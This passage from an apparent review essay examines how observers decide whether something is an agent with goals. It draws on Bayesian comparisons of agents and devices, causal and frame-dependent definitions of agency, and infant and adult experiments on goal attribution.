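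The Martian matters more if we accept the physicist Carlo Rovelli's account of agency. *Agency in Physics* (Rovelli, 2020) argues that calling something an agent means describing events in a way that leaves out some of the physical links. A gas heats up when something compresses it, whether a person pushes a piston or the wind drives air down a mountainside. For someone studying the gas, the person and the wind are both agents, because she is not interested in what made them push. Rovelli reserves the term "independent agent" for a system whose internal workings are too complex for us to reconstruct, such as a man deciding whether to open a door. Nothing would be too complex for the Martian, so its description would contain no independent agents, although Dennett's pattern would still be there.

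All actual observers have limits, but those limits differ. Dennett notes that people with little mechanical ability find it handy to think of a thermostat as wanting the room warmer, while engineers understand how it works and don't need to. If goals are worth using only where they save effort, which things count as agents could depend on the observer's abilities.

### Ten moves of a dot

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system a device if the observer describes it directly by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent if she describes it by what it is trying to achieve. She starts with equal confidence in the two descriptions and updates by Bayes' rule:

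P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

Each description covers many specific hypotheses, and she has to divide her confidence among them. A description that could have fitted almost any path therefore gains little support from fitting the one she saw.

Suppose a dot can move up, down, left or right, and it moves right ten times in a row. If it moves at random, the probability of this path is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. If the dot is an agent with one of ten equally likely targets, and it makes the right move for its target 90% of the time, the probability is about 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or 0.035. Only one of the targets lies to the right, and the other nine add almost nothing because every move would be a mistake for them. If the dot is a device that drifts in one of four equally likely directions and keeps to it 90% of the time, the probability is about 0.25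 × 0.9¹⁰, or 0.087.

| Hypothesis | Probability of the path | Compared with a random mover |
|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 0.00000095 | 1 |
| Agent with ten possible targets | 0.035 | 37,000 times higher |
| Device with four possible directions | 0.087 | 91,000 times higher |

The evidence favours the drifting device over the agent by 2.5 to 1, entirely because the device has four possible directions and the agent has ten possible targets. An observer who compared the agent only with the random mover would think she had overwhelming evidence of a goal. Someone who thought only two targets were possible would favour the agent over the device by 2 to 1. Watching the dot move further right would never settle the matter, because each further step is equally probable under both hypotheses.

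As with the creature that wanted one of two objects, changing the scene helps distinguish the agent from the drifting device. If someone moves the target directly above the dot, the agent should go up with probability 0.9. The device should go up only when it makes an error in that direction, with probability 0.1/3. Each upward step favours the agent by 27 to 1. One step turns odds of 2.5 to 1 for the device into about 11 to 1 for the agent, and a second makes them almost 300 to 1. Five steps would outweigh an initial bias of a million to one. If the dot carries on to the right instead, each step favours the device by the same factor.

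An obstacle can work equally well. Suppose a wall means that the only short route to the target is five steps right and then five up. If the dot takes that route, the evidence favours an agent over the drifting device by nearly three million to one. But the observer may then think of a device that drifts until it meets a wall and always turns the same way there. This device has eight versions, given four starting directions and two ways to turn, and the evidence favours it over an agent by 1.25 to 1. She would also have to move the target to rule it out. Developmental psychologists use the same method when they show infants a detour and then take the wall away. The strength of the evidence from such a test depends on which simple devices would also have passed it.

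### What counts as a device or a goal

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle that they steered around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. Their devices were more complex than the drifting dot, because a device could respond to its own last move and to what was directly in front of it. This allows more than 10¹⁴ different fixed rules. Each agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons, and it could make mistakes.

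| Path of the triangle | Favoured description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Goes in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Follows the walls | Device | More than 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | Agent that can change its goal | 700 trillion to 1 |
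| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route gave stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions would rarely have led there. The method classified the random path as a device only because it has no third option, and a hypothesis of pure chance would have fit that path better than either of the two.

The triangle that switched goals shows that two observers can see the same movements, calculate the odds correctly, and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because they have different ideas of what an agent is. An observer who allows agents to switch goals occasionally gets odds of 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent. One who assumes that an agent's goal never changes finds the same path far too inefficient for an agent, and gets odds of about a trillion to one in favour of the device.

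Outside the maze, Orseau and colleagues discuss three of Dennett's examples informally. A falling stone is a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when the room is below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is strongly agent-like even without searching ahead, because a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal is just to win at Go.

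This mathematics also allows for an observer like the Martian. Suppose she considers every possible computer program as a device, trusts shorter programs more, and does not care how long they take to run. One of these programs works out what an agent with a given goal would do. Calling an agent a device then adds only a fixed penalty for the length of that program, however long she watches. If she instead penalises devices for running time but does not penalise agents for planning, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with an extra penalty on agents, for example by counting every goal as twice its actual length. They present their definition as relative to the observer, who has to choose this adjustment among other things.

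### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to this method. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that no goal could shorten it. The method also uses only what the system actually does, so an object that serves a goal by chance may be classed as an agent. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

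Their own definition is that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. Their example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares, with ice on the floor. It goes the way it means to go 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and if it heads left, 30%, so it should head right. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it should switch. It should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, because it would then get the cheese more often by setting off away from it. A mouse that simply ran towards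 the smell of cheese would switch in the first case but not in the second.

This test and the comparison of agents and devices are both attempts to make the same philosophical idea precise, but they give different answers. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Similarly, a program that learns by trial and error is usually an agent only in combination with its training, because once training ends its responses are fixed and it can no longer adapt to a change in what its actions do. By this standard AlphaGo's network alone would not be an agent, although its goal describes it well enough for the other test to count it as one.

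### Four choices that come before the verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that disagreements of this kind are unavoidable. They divide a 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran and two colleagues into four conditions: an agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal or norm, and adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions first requires a choice that the system itself does not settle. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

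Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick could be part of the agent or part of its environment, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, an engineer could count a learning program's whole neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers. Some standard measures of the agent's performance depend on that choice.

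Abel and colleagues argue that the source of an action generally depends on which variables the observer includes in her causal model, even if it seems clear when a bird flaps its wings or a wrecking ball knocks down a wall. They take this point from Kenton and colleagues, who apply it to a learning program with two parts: an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward each will bring. Their method identifies two agents with different goals when every variable is included, but only one when some are left out. Both descriptions are accurate, just as an observer can describe a company as one agent or as many employees. Two observers could therefore identify different agents without contradicting each other.

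Whether a system adapts depends on what the observer counts as a change in behaviour. Suppose a program always gives the same response to the same input, and turns left at one junction and right at another. An observer who counts the different turns as a change in behaviour will say the program adapts to its location, while one who counts only changes to the rule linking junctions to turns will say it does not adapt. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

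Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. For each condition, they show that many systems have at least two available frames. They also call the choice between frames arbitrary, which is a stronger claim, because one available frame can predict much better than another.

### Why behaviour alone leaves goals open

The remaining condition, having a goal, is the hardest to apply because, as Abel and colleagues point out, every system that produces outputs can be described as pursuing something. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could be described as having that temperature as its goal, and a rock could be described as having the goal of rolling down the hill.

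The problem has a precise form in inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. They represent a goal as a reward function, which gives every outcome a score. If every outcome scores zero, every possible behaviour is optimal, so the zero reward function is consistent with anything the system does. A reward for doing exactly what the system did is also consistent with its behaviour. More observations of the same kind will not exclude either reward function.

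But a goal can be consistent with a behaviour without predicting it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better an observer predicts a system by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese, and allows for its level of skill, gives its choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. The zero reward function also scores 0 for every mouse, because a mouse that does not care what happens could do anything, so this measure rules out one of the two trivial goals.

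Goal-based prediction still depends on which variables the researcher chooses. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions. They exclude such goals by measuring only goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up, and they acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the variables chosen. A system might appear to have no goal because the researcher left out the variable its goal concerns.

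Sensible-looking goals can be just as hard to tell apart. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. It may dislike cheese, or it may want cheese and be completely wrong about how to get it. In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues gave a simulated agent a goal area at the edge of a grid and made the area larger. As the goal became easier to reach, reaching it became weaker evidence that the agent wanted it. But when they searched over many possible goals, the score stayed high. The agent's best strategy was to head for the nearest part of the area, so it looked as if it wanted only those squares. An observer could discover this mistake by blocking the nearest squares to see whether the agent went to the others, but not by watching more of the same trips.

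So the claim that behaviour does not determine an agent's goal is strongest for an observer who can only watch. Experiments rule out many of the alternative goals, as moving the target did for the dot, but not all of them, because someone can always invent a more complicated goal that also fits the new results. To choose among the goals that remain, the observer has to rely on a preference she already had for simple goals, or for goals about certain variables.

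### Whether agency would stop being objective

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. If they are right, anyone who accepts frame-dependence would have to give up the idea that agency is objective. That does not show that frame-dependence is false, since agency may not be objective.

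The consequence is also less clear than Kagan and colleagues suggest. A passenger walking along a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and people on the train and on the platform can agree about both. In the same way, two observers could agree that the thermostat with its designers passes Kenton and colleagues' test and that the thermostat alone fails it. They would only have to say which boundary they mean when they ask whether the thermostat is an agent.

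Kagan and colleagues try to avoid the problem by looking inside the system, since two systems can behave alike but work very differently. They distinguish three classes. Class I systems react to inputs without memory. Class II systems have memory but process information by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done. Only Class III systems could be agents, although not all of them are.

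An observer still has to decide what counts as the rule. If a system has settings that change with experience, and those settings are part of its rule, then the rule changes and the system is in Class III. If the settings are part of its memory, a fixed procedure updates them and the system is in Class II. Abel and colleagues described the same choice for adaptation. Even the examples in Kagan and colleagues' paper are hard to tell apart. The paper puts classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although a bang-bang controller switches fully on or fully off.

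In a related attempt, Horibe and Suzuki (*Agency at the Interface*, 2025) separate the summaries an observer makes of a system from those the system makes of itself and uses to control what it does. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because in its usual surroundings warmth means that oxygen is about to run out. If warmth stops being a sign of low oxygen, the bacteria can evolve to weaken this response. The cell itself uses temperature as a summary, whether or not any biologist has noticed. This is a good reason to think that some of the variables in a frame could come from the system. But a biologist still has to find them, and Horibe and Suzuki's definition of agency still depends partly on the observer, because it refers to how far the observer's model falls short of the system's own workings.

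### Whether observers could converge on the frame

A different reply accepts that every judgement about agency needs a frame, and adds that observers may choose the same one. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they suggest that Dennett's idea could become a principle of preferring the one that predicts or explains best. Limited observers would then converge on a frame for the same reason that they converge on goals within it, which is that it lets them predict with little computation.

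The triangle that changed goals shows how this could happen. An observer who assumes that agents never change their goals has to treat it as a device, and her description of its path is about 49 bits longer than one from an observer who allows goals to change. If she keeps seeing such paths and can revise her assumptions, she has a strong reason to change her idea of an agent, even if nobody tells her to.

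The need to predict well could similarly affect where observers draw an agent's boundary. While a person walks with a stick, an observer can conveniently treat the two as one thing because they move together. Once the person leans the stick against a door and leaves, that boundary complicates prediction, because half of the supposed agent has stopped pursuing anything. An observer who sees many such episodes would do better to draw the boundary around the person and separately note when the stick is in use. An observer who only ever saw the person walking with the stick would have no reason to separate them. Agreement about the boundary therefore depends on having seen the right variety of episodes, as it did for the creature's goal and the wall.

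This reply shows that needing a frame does not rule out convergence, but neither Dennett's argument nor the calculations show that real observers do choose the same frame. The reply also works much better for some systems than for others. The odds that the triangle that took 66 steps to reach its balloon was an agent were 98,000 to 1, so an observer who began a thousand times more inclined towards devices would still conclude that it was an agent, by 98 to 1. With a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple, so even a slight initial preference decides which one an observer chooses. Ease of prediction therefore gives observers little reason to agree about thermostats, and two observers could go on disagreeing without either predicting worse than the other.

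## What infants and adults treat as an agent

Finding out whether real observers agree about which things have goals requires experiments. Infants cannot answer questions, so psychologists infer what infants expect from how long the infants look.

### What a long look can show

In a typical experiment, an infant sits on a parent's lap and watches one event repeatedly. Each showing lasts until the infant looks away for about two seconds. The looks get shorter as the event becomes familiar, and many experimenters move on once the last three add up to less than half of the first three. They then change the scene and show two new events, only one of which fits the expectation they want to test. If infants look longer at the event that doesn't fit, the experimenters conclude that the infants had the expectation.

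But infants also look longer at things that are only visually new, such as a different colour or an unfamiliar path. Careful experimenters therefore try to make the unexpected event look at least as familiar as the expected one. Critics argue that infants may still be reacting to a visual difference, and that the samples are too small to trust.

*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) examined both criticisms using 76 experiments with 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. Some experiments were about objects, such as a ball that hovers without support, and others were about agents. Infants looked about 1.7 seconds longer at an expected event with a new appearance than at the last familiar one, and another 2.1 seconds longer at an unexpected event. Infants who tired quickly of the familiar event reacted more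 strongly to a new appearance, but not to an unexpected event. Older infants reacted less to unexpected events, but not to new appearances. Because different factors influenced the two effects, a single reaction to visual change probably doesn't explain both.

The average effect of an unexpected event is small, at 0.29 standard deviations. One of two statistical checks suggested that weaker results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this reduces the estimate to 0.17 or 0.23, depending on the method. A single experiment with 16 or 24 infants could easily miss an effect of this size or exaggerate it.

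It is also unclear what a long look means. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, Dunn and Bremner (2016) let six-month-olds get used to an object, then either showed them a different one or secretly switched it. Total looking time rose in both cases and did not distinguish them, although the infants looked towards other people more after the secret switch. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues review ten years of ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant experiment in many laboratories. They list surprise, interest, confusion and preference as possible reasons for a long look, and say that most tasks cannot separate them. The most informative experiments therefore compare groups of infants who see the same test events but have different reasons to expect a goal.

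### Jumping over a barrier

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) made such a comparison in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, whose title borrows Dennett's phrase. They showed twelve-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier and came to rest against a large circle. Then they removed the barrier. In one test event the small circle made the same jump as before, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

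The jump was the more familiar movement, so an infant reacting only to visual change should have looked longer at the straight path, but the infants looked longer at the jump. A control group had seen the small circle make the same jump with the barrier behind the circle, where it blocked nothing. These infants then saw the same two test events but did not show this pattern. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports that nine-month-olds gave the same results as twelve-month-olds in both conditions.

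These infants seem to have expected the circle to reach its target by an efficient route. But they could have formed this expectation without attributing a goal to the circle, from a rule such as "it jumps when something is in its way". Moving the target would separate the two explanations, as it would for the dot that might be an agent or a drifting device.

In a later animation by Csibra and his colleagues, twelve-month-olds watched a large ball follow a small one. The small ball went through a gap that was too narrow for the large ball, which went round the barriers and continued after it. Both balls left the screen before the infants saw the chase end. The researchers then revealed the part of the scene where the balls had gone, and the small ball stopped there. The infants looked longer if the large ball changed course and went past the small one than if it stopped beside it. In another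 test, the gap was wide enough for both balls, and infants looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. An infant could predict where the large ball should stop from the goal of catching the small ball, but not from a rule about barriers.

Csibra thinks that infants do this without attributing any mental states. On his account, they relate the agent's action, the physical obstacles and the end state, and can work out any one of these from the other two by assuming that the action is efficient. He calls this the teleological stance. Dennett's intentional stance also requires attributing beliefs and desires, which *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) argues children add later. If so, young infants have something close to the concept of an agent, but it does not yet include a mind.

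### Reaching for a toy

Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiment, described by Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016) in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, tested whether infants connect an action with an object or with a place. Infants aged six and nine months watched a hand grasp one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand went to the same place and took the other toy than when it went to the new place and took the same toy. Later experiments found that infants do not expect a second person to want the toy that the first person chose, so they seem to attach the goal to an individual.

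*Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* raises the alternative explanation that infants look mostly at the grasped toy while they are getting used to the scene. The other toy is then newer to them, so it may hold their attention when the hand later picks it up. But infants do not usually show the same pattern when a mechanical claw does the grasping, as Hamlin and Baron (2014) note in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*. Novelty could explain this difference only if a claw draws less attention to the toy than a hand does.

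Csibra has a different reservation, which is that an infant could connect a hand with a toy without understanding that the hand moved in order to get it. A follow-up by Woodward and Jessica Sommerville addressed this by using two transparent boxes with a different toy in each. Twelve-month-olds saw a hand touch a box, open it and take out the toy. When the toys changed places, the infants expected the hand to go to the other box. They did not expect this if the toys had been in front of the boxes, where touching a box did not help to get a toy.

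Robson and Kuhlmeier also describe evidence that acting helps infants attribute goals to others. Three-month-olds can rarely grasp anything, but they can pick up Velcro toys when wearing Velcro mittens. After practising with these mittens, they passed a version of Woodward's test in which the experimenter wore the same kind of mitten. Infants without this practice did not pass, and watching someone else use the mittens did not help. But infants also attribute goals to animated shapes and to bodies that move in impossible ways, and they cannot have learned about these movements by making them. Experience of acting may therefore speed up goal attribution without being necessary for it.

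### Following the gaze of a furry brown object

The third of these early studies measured where infants looked rather than how long they looked. By their first birthday, infants often turn to look where an adult is looking. *Whose gaze will infants follow?* (Johnson, Slaughter and Carey, 1998) tested whether they would do the same for something that was neither a person nor an animal. The researchers built an object about the size of a dog, covered in brown fake fur, with no clear limbs. It could beep, flash a light and rotate on a hidden turntable.

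Eighty-three twelve-month-olds each spent a minute facing either an object or an adult stranger. For some infants, the object beeped when they made a sound and flashed when they moved. For others, it beeped and flashed just as much, but at times unrelated to what they did. In half of the object conditions, it also had eyes, a nose and ears. The object then turned 45 degrees to one side. The score was the number of times infants looked the way it had turned minus the number of times they looked the other way.

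| What the infant faced | Responded to the infant | Had a face | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult stranger | yes | yes | 1.62 |
| Furry object | yes | yes | 1.54 |
| Furry object | yes | no | 1.35 |
| Furry object | no | yes | 1.18 |
| Furry object | no | no | −0.46 |

Either a face or responsive behaviour was enough for infants to follow the object's turn, and adding the other made little difference. Infants followed the object with both features about as readily as they followed a person. The score in the last row was not reliably different from zero, although the object had the same fur and shape and made the same turn. Adults who saw the object under similar conditions said things like "it was looking around the room" in the same conditions where infants followed its turn, and otherwise described a brown thing that made noise and moved.

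This is good evidence that infants and adults use some of the same cues, but following something's gaze differs from expecting it to pursue a goal. Csibra argues that infants use separate systems for the two in their first year. One is triggered by a face or a responsive object, and picks out things that attend to the world and communicate about it. The other is triggered by efficient movement, and picks out things with goals. He found no evidence that infants of this age carry conclusions from one system to the other, and he suggests that they combine the two in their second year. The adult category "agent" may therefore begin as two categories that happen to pick out mostly the same things, since nearly everything an infant meets that looks at things also has goals.

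### Movement that starts by itself

*When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) reviews experiments in which babies only a few days old preferred to look at shapes that started moving by themselves or changed speed. Babies that young have seen very little, so they probably did not learn this preference from watching people.

An infant's preference for something shows that it attracts their attention, but does not establish that infants are born recognising agents. A wind-up toy car starts by itself without having a goal, and twelve-month-olds did not follow the furry object when it turned on its own. According to Fields (2014), in *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency*, self-propelled movement is still not enough to indicate an agent to infants at 18 months. Csibra reports that infants are more likely to attribute goals to things that move by themselves, but also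 do so when they have no direct evidence of what started the movement.

Two experiments show that infants aged six and a half months also need a cue, either a human-like appearance or a varied route, before they expect something to act efficiently. In the first, infants saw a person, a robot with a human-like face or a plain rectangular block go round an obstacle to reach a target. They looked longer when the person or the robot later made an unnecessary detour, but not when the block did. In the second, all the infants watched a plain block. They looked longer at the unnecessary detour only if they had already seen the block use two equally efficient routes rather than one.

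The two routes gave infants evidence that the block was trying to reach the target, since a block that just repeated a movement would have taken the same route each time. An observer comparing agents with devices would draw the same conclusion for the same reason. Infants may make a similar inference as early as three months. Torabian and Grossman report that three-month-olds who watched a self-propelled box keep approaching a cone looked longer when the box went to a new object instead.

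### Which infant results have held up

The finding that infants expect agents to act efficiently has held up best. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025) tested it again, as a control for another experiment, in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*. Twenty-four twelve-month-olds watched a yellow circle approach a strawberry. The infants looked for 17.3 seconds on average when the circle took a needless detour and 10.0 seconds when it went straight there. The Bayes factor was about 324, meaning the data were about 324 times as probable if infants distinguished the two routes as if they did not. Csibra worked on both this experiment and the original, so this isn't an independent replication. However, Kunin and colleagues combined studies from many laboratories and found no evidence that expectations about agents produced weaker effects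 than expectations about physical objects.

The main experiments by Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues tested what infants expect when one agent helps another. Infants first saw a green square clear the way for the circle. In the first experiment, the square then opened either a door that gave the circle a short path or one that gave it a longer path. In the second, it moved either an obstacle that was in the circle's way or one that was not. The infants did not look reliably longer at the less helpful action in either experiment. The data from the second were about nine times as probable if infants had no expectation about helping as if they had one. Three-year-olds, by contrast, could point out which of two characters had helped. So the twelve-month-olds had an expectation about how an agent would pursue its own goal, but apparently not about how it would help another agent reach a goal.

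In 2011, Kiley Hamlin and Karen Wynn showed nine-month-olds a puppet trying to open a box. A second puppet helped it, and a third slammed the lid. They reported that 75% of the infants then reached for the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, repeated the experiment twice, with advice from Hamlin before the second attempt. In the first attempt, 15 of 24 infants chose the helper, and in the second, 12 of 24 did. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used a different scenario, also with Hamlin's advice, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. Across these three later experiments, 54% of infants chose the helper, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

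ManyBabies then ran a much larger test in 37 laboratories, using a scene in which one character helps a climber up a hill and another pushes it down. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports no preference for the helper. But *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports that infants looked more at a character that had returned a ball to its owner than at one that had kept it. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, and the ball scenario may produce a larger effect than the hill or the box. An infant who has no preference between a helper and a hinderer could still regard both as agents, so the failures to find a preference do not count against goal attribution.

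The evidence about false beliefs has weakened in a similar way. In a 2005 experiment, 15-month-olds watched a person leave a toy in one place, and the toy was then moved without her seeing. They looked longer when she searched in the new place than when she searched where she had left it. Many psychologists concluded that the infants knew what she falsely believed. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes a weaker interpretation, in which infants predict what she will do from something simpler than an idea of her belief.

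Other experiments measured whether toddlers look ahead to where someone with a false belief is about to search. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* tested 160 children aged 25 months and found no sign that they did. In a large replication, Kaltefleiter (2022) found that children looked to the correct place more often than chance in one version of the task and less often than chance in the other. This suggests that something about the scenes, rather than the person's belief, guided their looking.

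The ManyBabies project on this subject first tested an easier distinction, between someone who knows where an object has gone and someone who does not. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, found that where 703 adults looked in anticipation depended on whether the agent knew the object's location, but where 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months looked did not. In pilot studies, toddlers of this age had looked ahead to where an agent's goal would take it. Toddlers may understand more about other people's knowledge than this task revealed. In the two-laboratory replication, for instance, the children barely anticipated even simple actions, so that test could not have shown whether they understood beliefs. Still, the evidence that infants attribute goals is much firmer than the evidence that they attribute knowledge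 or beliefs.

### What adults see in moving shapes

Adults attribute more than goals to moving shapes. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle that opens and closes. All but one of the 34 viewers in their first group described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who fought, chased each other or hid. Torabian and Grossman mention a three-year-old who watched a similar film and explained that the daddy was chasing the little one, failed to catch him, and "got mad and broke the house".

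Even a single dot on a blank background can look alive if it changes speed or direction without anything touching it. A short line looks more alive if it turns to point the way it is moving than if it follows the same path without turning. These experiments measure whether people see a thing as animate, not whether they think it has a goal.

Judging what several shapes are doing together seems to require more than detecting simple movements, although psychologists disagree about how much more. One group reduced aerial videos of people to moving shapes and asked viewers whether the shapes were interacting. A computer model with no explicit representation of goals predicted the answers accurately. Another group showed films in the style of Heider and Simmel forwards and backwards, and viewers judged the interactions differently in the two directions. Playing a film backwards preserves the distances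 between the shapes at each moment but reverses the order of events, so a chase no longer leads to an escape. Adults may therefore notice an interaction from simple movements and use an understanding of goals to work out what it is about.

### Do people see too many agents?

People also talk about goals where there are none, as when they shout at computers or call storms angry. Hamlin and Baron give the usual evolutionary explanation, which is that mistaking a garden hose for a snake does little harm, while mistaking a snake for a hose can be fatal. Natural selection should therefore have favoured people who saw agents too often over those who saw them too rarely.

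The argument follows from a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that the object is a snake, M the cost of missing a snake and F the cost of a false alarm. Jumping back is the better choice when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

If missing a snake is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, a person should jump whenever the probability of a snake is above 1%. Suppose she meets 1,000 objects that each have a 2% chance of being a snake. If she jumps at all of them, she will have about 980 false alarms. If she ignores them all, she will miss about 20 snakes, which is as harmful as 1,980 false alarms. She does better to jump every time, even though she will be wrong about 98% of the time.

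However, this is a reason to act cautiously, not to believe anything false. She can jump back while correctly thinking that the object is probably a hose. The calculation is also about danger rather than agency, so she has an equal reason to jump away from a falling branch and no reason to see goals in harmless things. When wrongly seeing an agent is the worse mistake, as for a hunter who would waste a day stalking a bush, the same reasoning favours seeing fewer agents. To explain a tendency to see agents everywhere, someone would have to add that evolution built the caution into perception and applied it to all agents alike.

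In an experiment by Hamlin and Baron, 40 six-month-olds watched a toy horse struggle to open a box until a mechanical claw either opened it or slammed it shut. The claw then repeatedly grasped one of two toys, as in Woodward's experiment. When the toys swapped places, infants treated the claw that had shut the box as having a goal, but not the claw that had opened it. A further experiment replaced the horse with another claw, and the results suggested that the difference came from the bad outcome for the horse, not from the way the claw moved.

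This fits the idea that people are especially quick to see agents behind harm. But the researchers had planned for 16 infants per group and added four more to each after a first look at the data, which makes a false positive somewhat more likely. The finding also gives little support to a dedicated bias toward counting anything doubtful as an agent, because such a bias should have made the infants see an agent in the helpful claw too, and they did not. It should also have made infants in other experiments see one in the unresponsive furry object and the block that always took the same route, but they did not.

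Several of the standard examples from adults also have other explanations. People who shout at a computer may not think it wants anything. In Heider and Simmel's film, somebody did move the shapes on purpose, so viewers who saw purposeful movement were not entirely wrong. Viewers make a clearer error when arrows move about a screen at random but always point at the same target. They see the arrows as a pack of hunters, and Fields reports that this impression interferes with keeping track of the objects. But outside a laboratory, such consistent pointing usually does come from an animal or a person, so an unbiased observer who relied on what is usually true would make the same mistake.

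Fields offers another explanation for why people see agents so readily. To recognise a toy that has moved overnight as the same toy, a child has to suppose that something moved it. Apart from agents, the only cause young infants seem to understand is one object visibly pushing another, so they fall back on an unseen agent. They later learn to infer hidden mechanisms instead, but doing so takes effort, which would explain why even professional physical scientists accept more explanations in terms of purpose when they have to answer quickly. Fields's explanation predicts errors about harmless changes as well as dangerous ones, while the argument from snakes predicts them mainly where there is a threat. The result with the two claws favours the argument from snakes, but it comes from only one small study. Overall, the evidence shows that people see agents easily and sometimes wrongly, but it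 does not establish that they have a mechanism dedicated to seeing them.

### What varies between cultures and languages

Agreement among infants would be stronger evidence if the infants came from more places. Kunin and colleagues note that their sample was probably mostly white infants from North America and Western Europe. Where infants grow up can affect even basic preferences. ManyBabies, which used recordings in North American English at every laboratory, found that infants generally prefer the sing-song way many adults talk to babies, but that the preference was stronger in infants growing up with that language. No comparable study has tested whether infants in different societies expect efficient action.

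The evidence about adults is better. In *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone* (2005), H. Clark Barrett and colleagues compared Germans with Shuar people, who live by hunting and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The participants watched pairs of moving shapes and judged whether the movements showed chasing, fighting, courting or some other activity. Both groups chose correctly more often than chance. Since the groups shared little culture, this supports the view that people everywhere can read some goals from movement. But every available answer implied that the shapes were agents, so the experiment didn't test whether people agree about which things are agents.

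Grammar is evidence about the second kind of agreement, because many unrelated languages require speakers to treat living and non-living things differently. In Russian, a masculine noun such as "cat" changes its ending when it is the object of a verb, while one such as "table" does not. Navajo speakers usually name a person before an animal and an animal before a thing, whichever acted, and use the verb to show who did what to whom. The ranking is much the same across languages, with people above animals and animals above objects. Most of these languages did not copy it from each other, so something about people or the world must make the distinction worth marking.

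Languages differ much more in where they draw the line between animate and inanimate. In Ojibwe, a language of the Great Lakes region, the words for stone and raspberry are grammatically animate, but the word for strawberry is inanimate. Russian has an animate word for a dead man and an inanimate word for a corpse. Ojibwe's classes don't show that its speakers think raspberries have goals and strawberries don't, because children learn a word's class as part of the language, whatever the original reason for it. Grammatical animacy also depends more on life and closeness to humans than on the pursuit of goals, so it is evidence that people agree about what is animate, but only indirect evidence that they agree about what is an agent.

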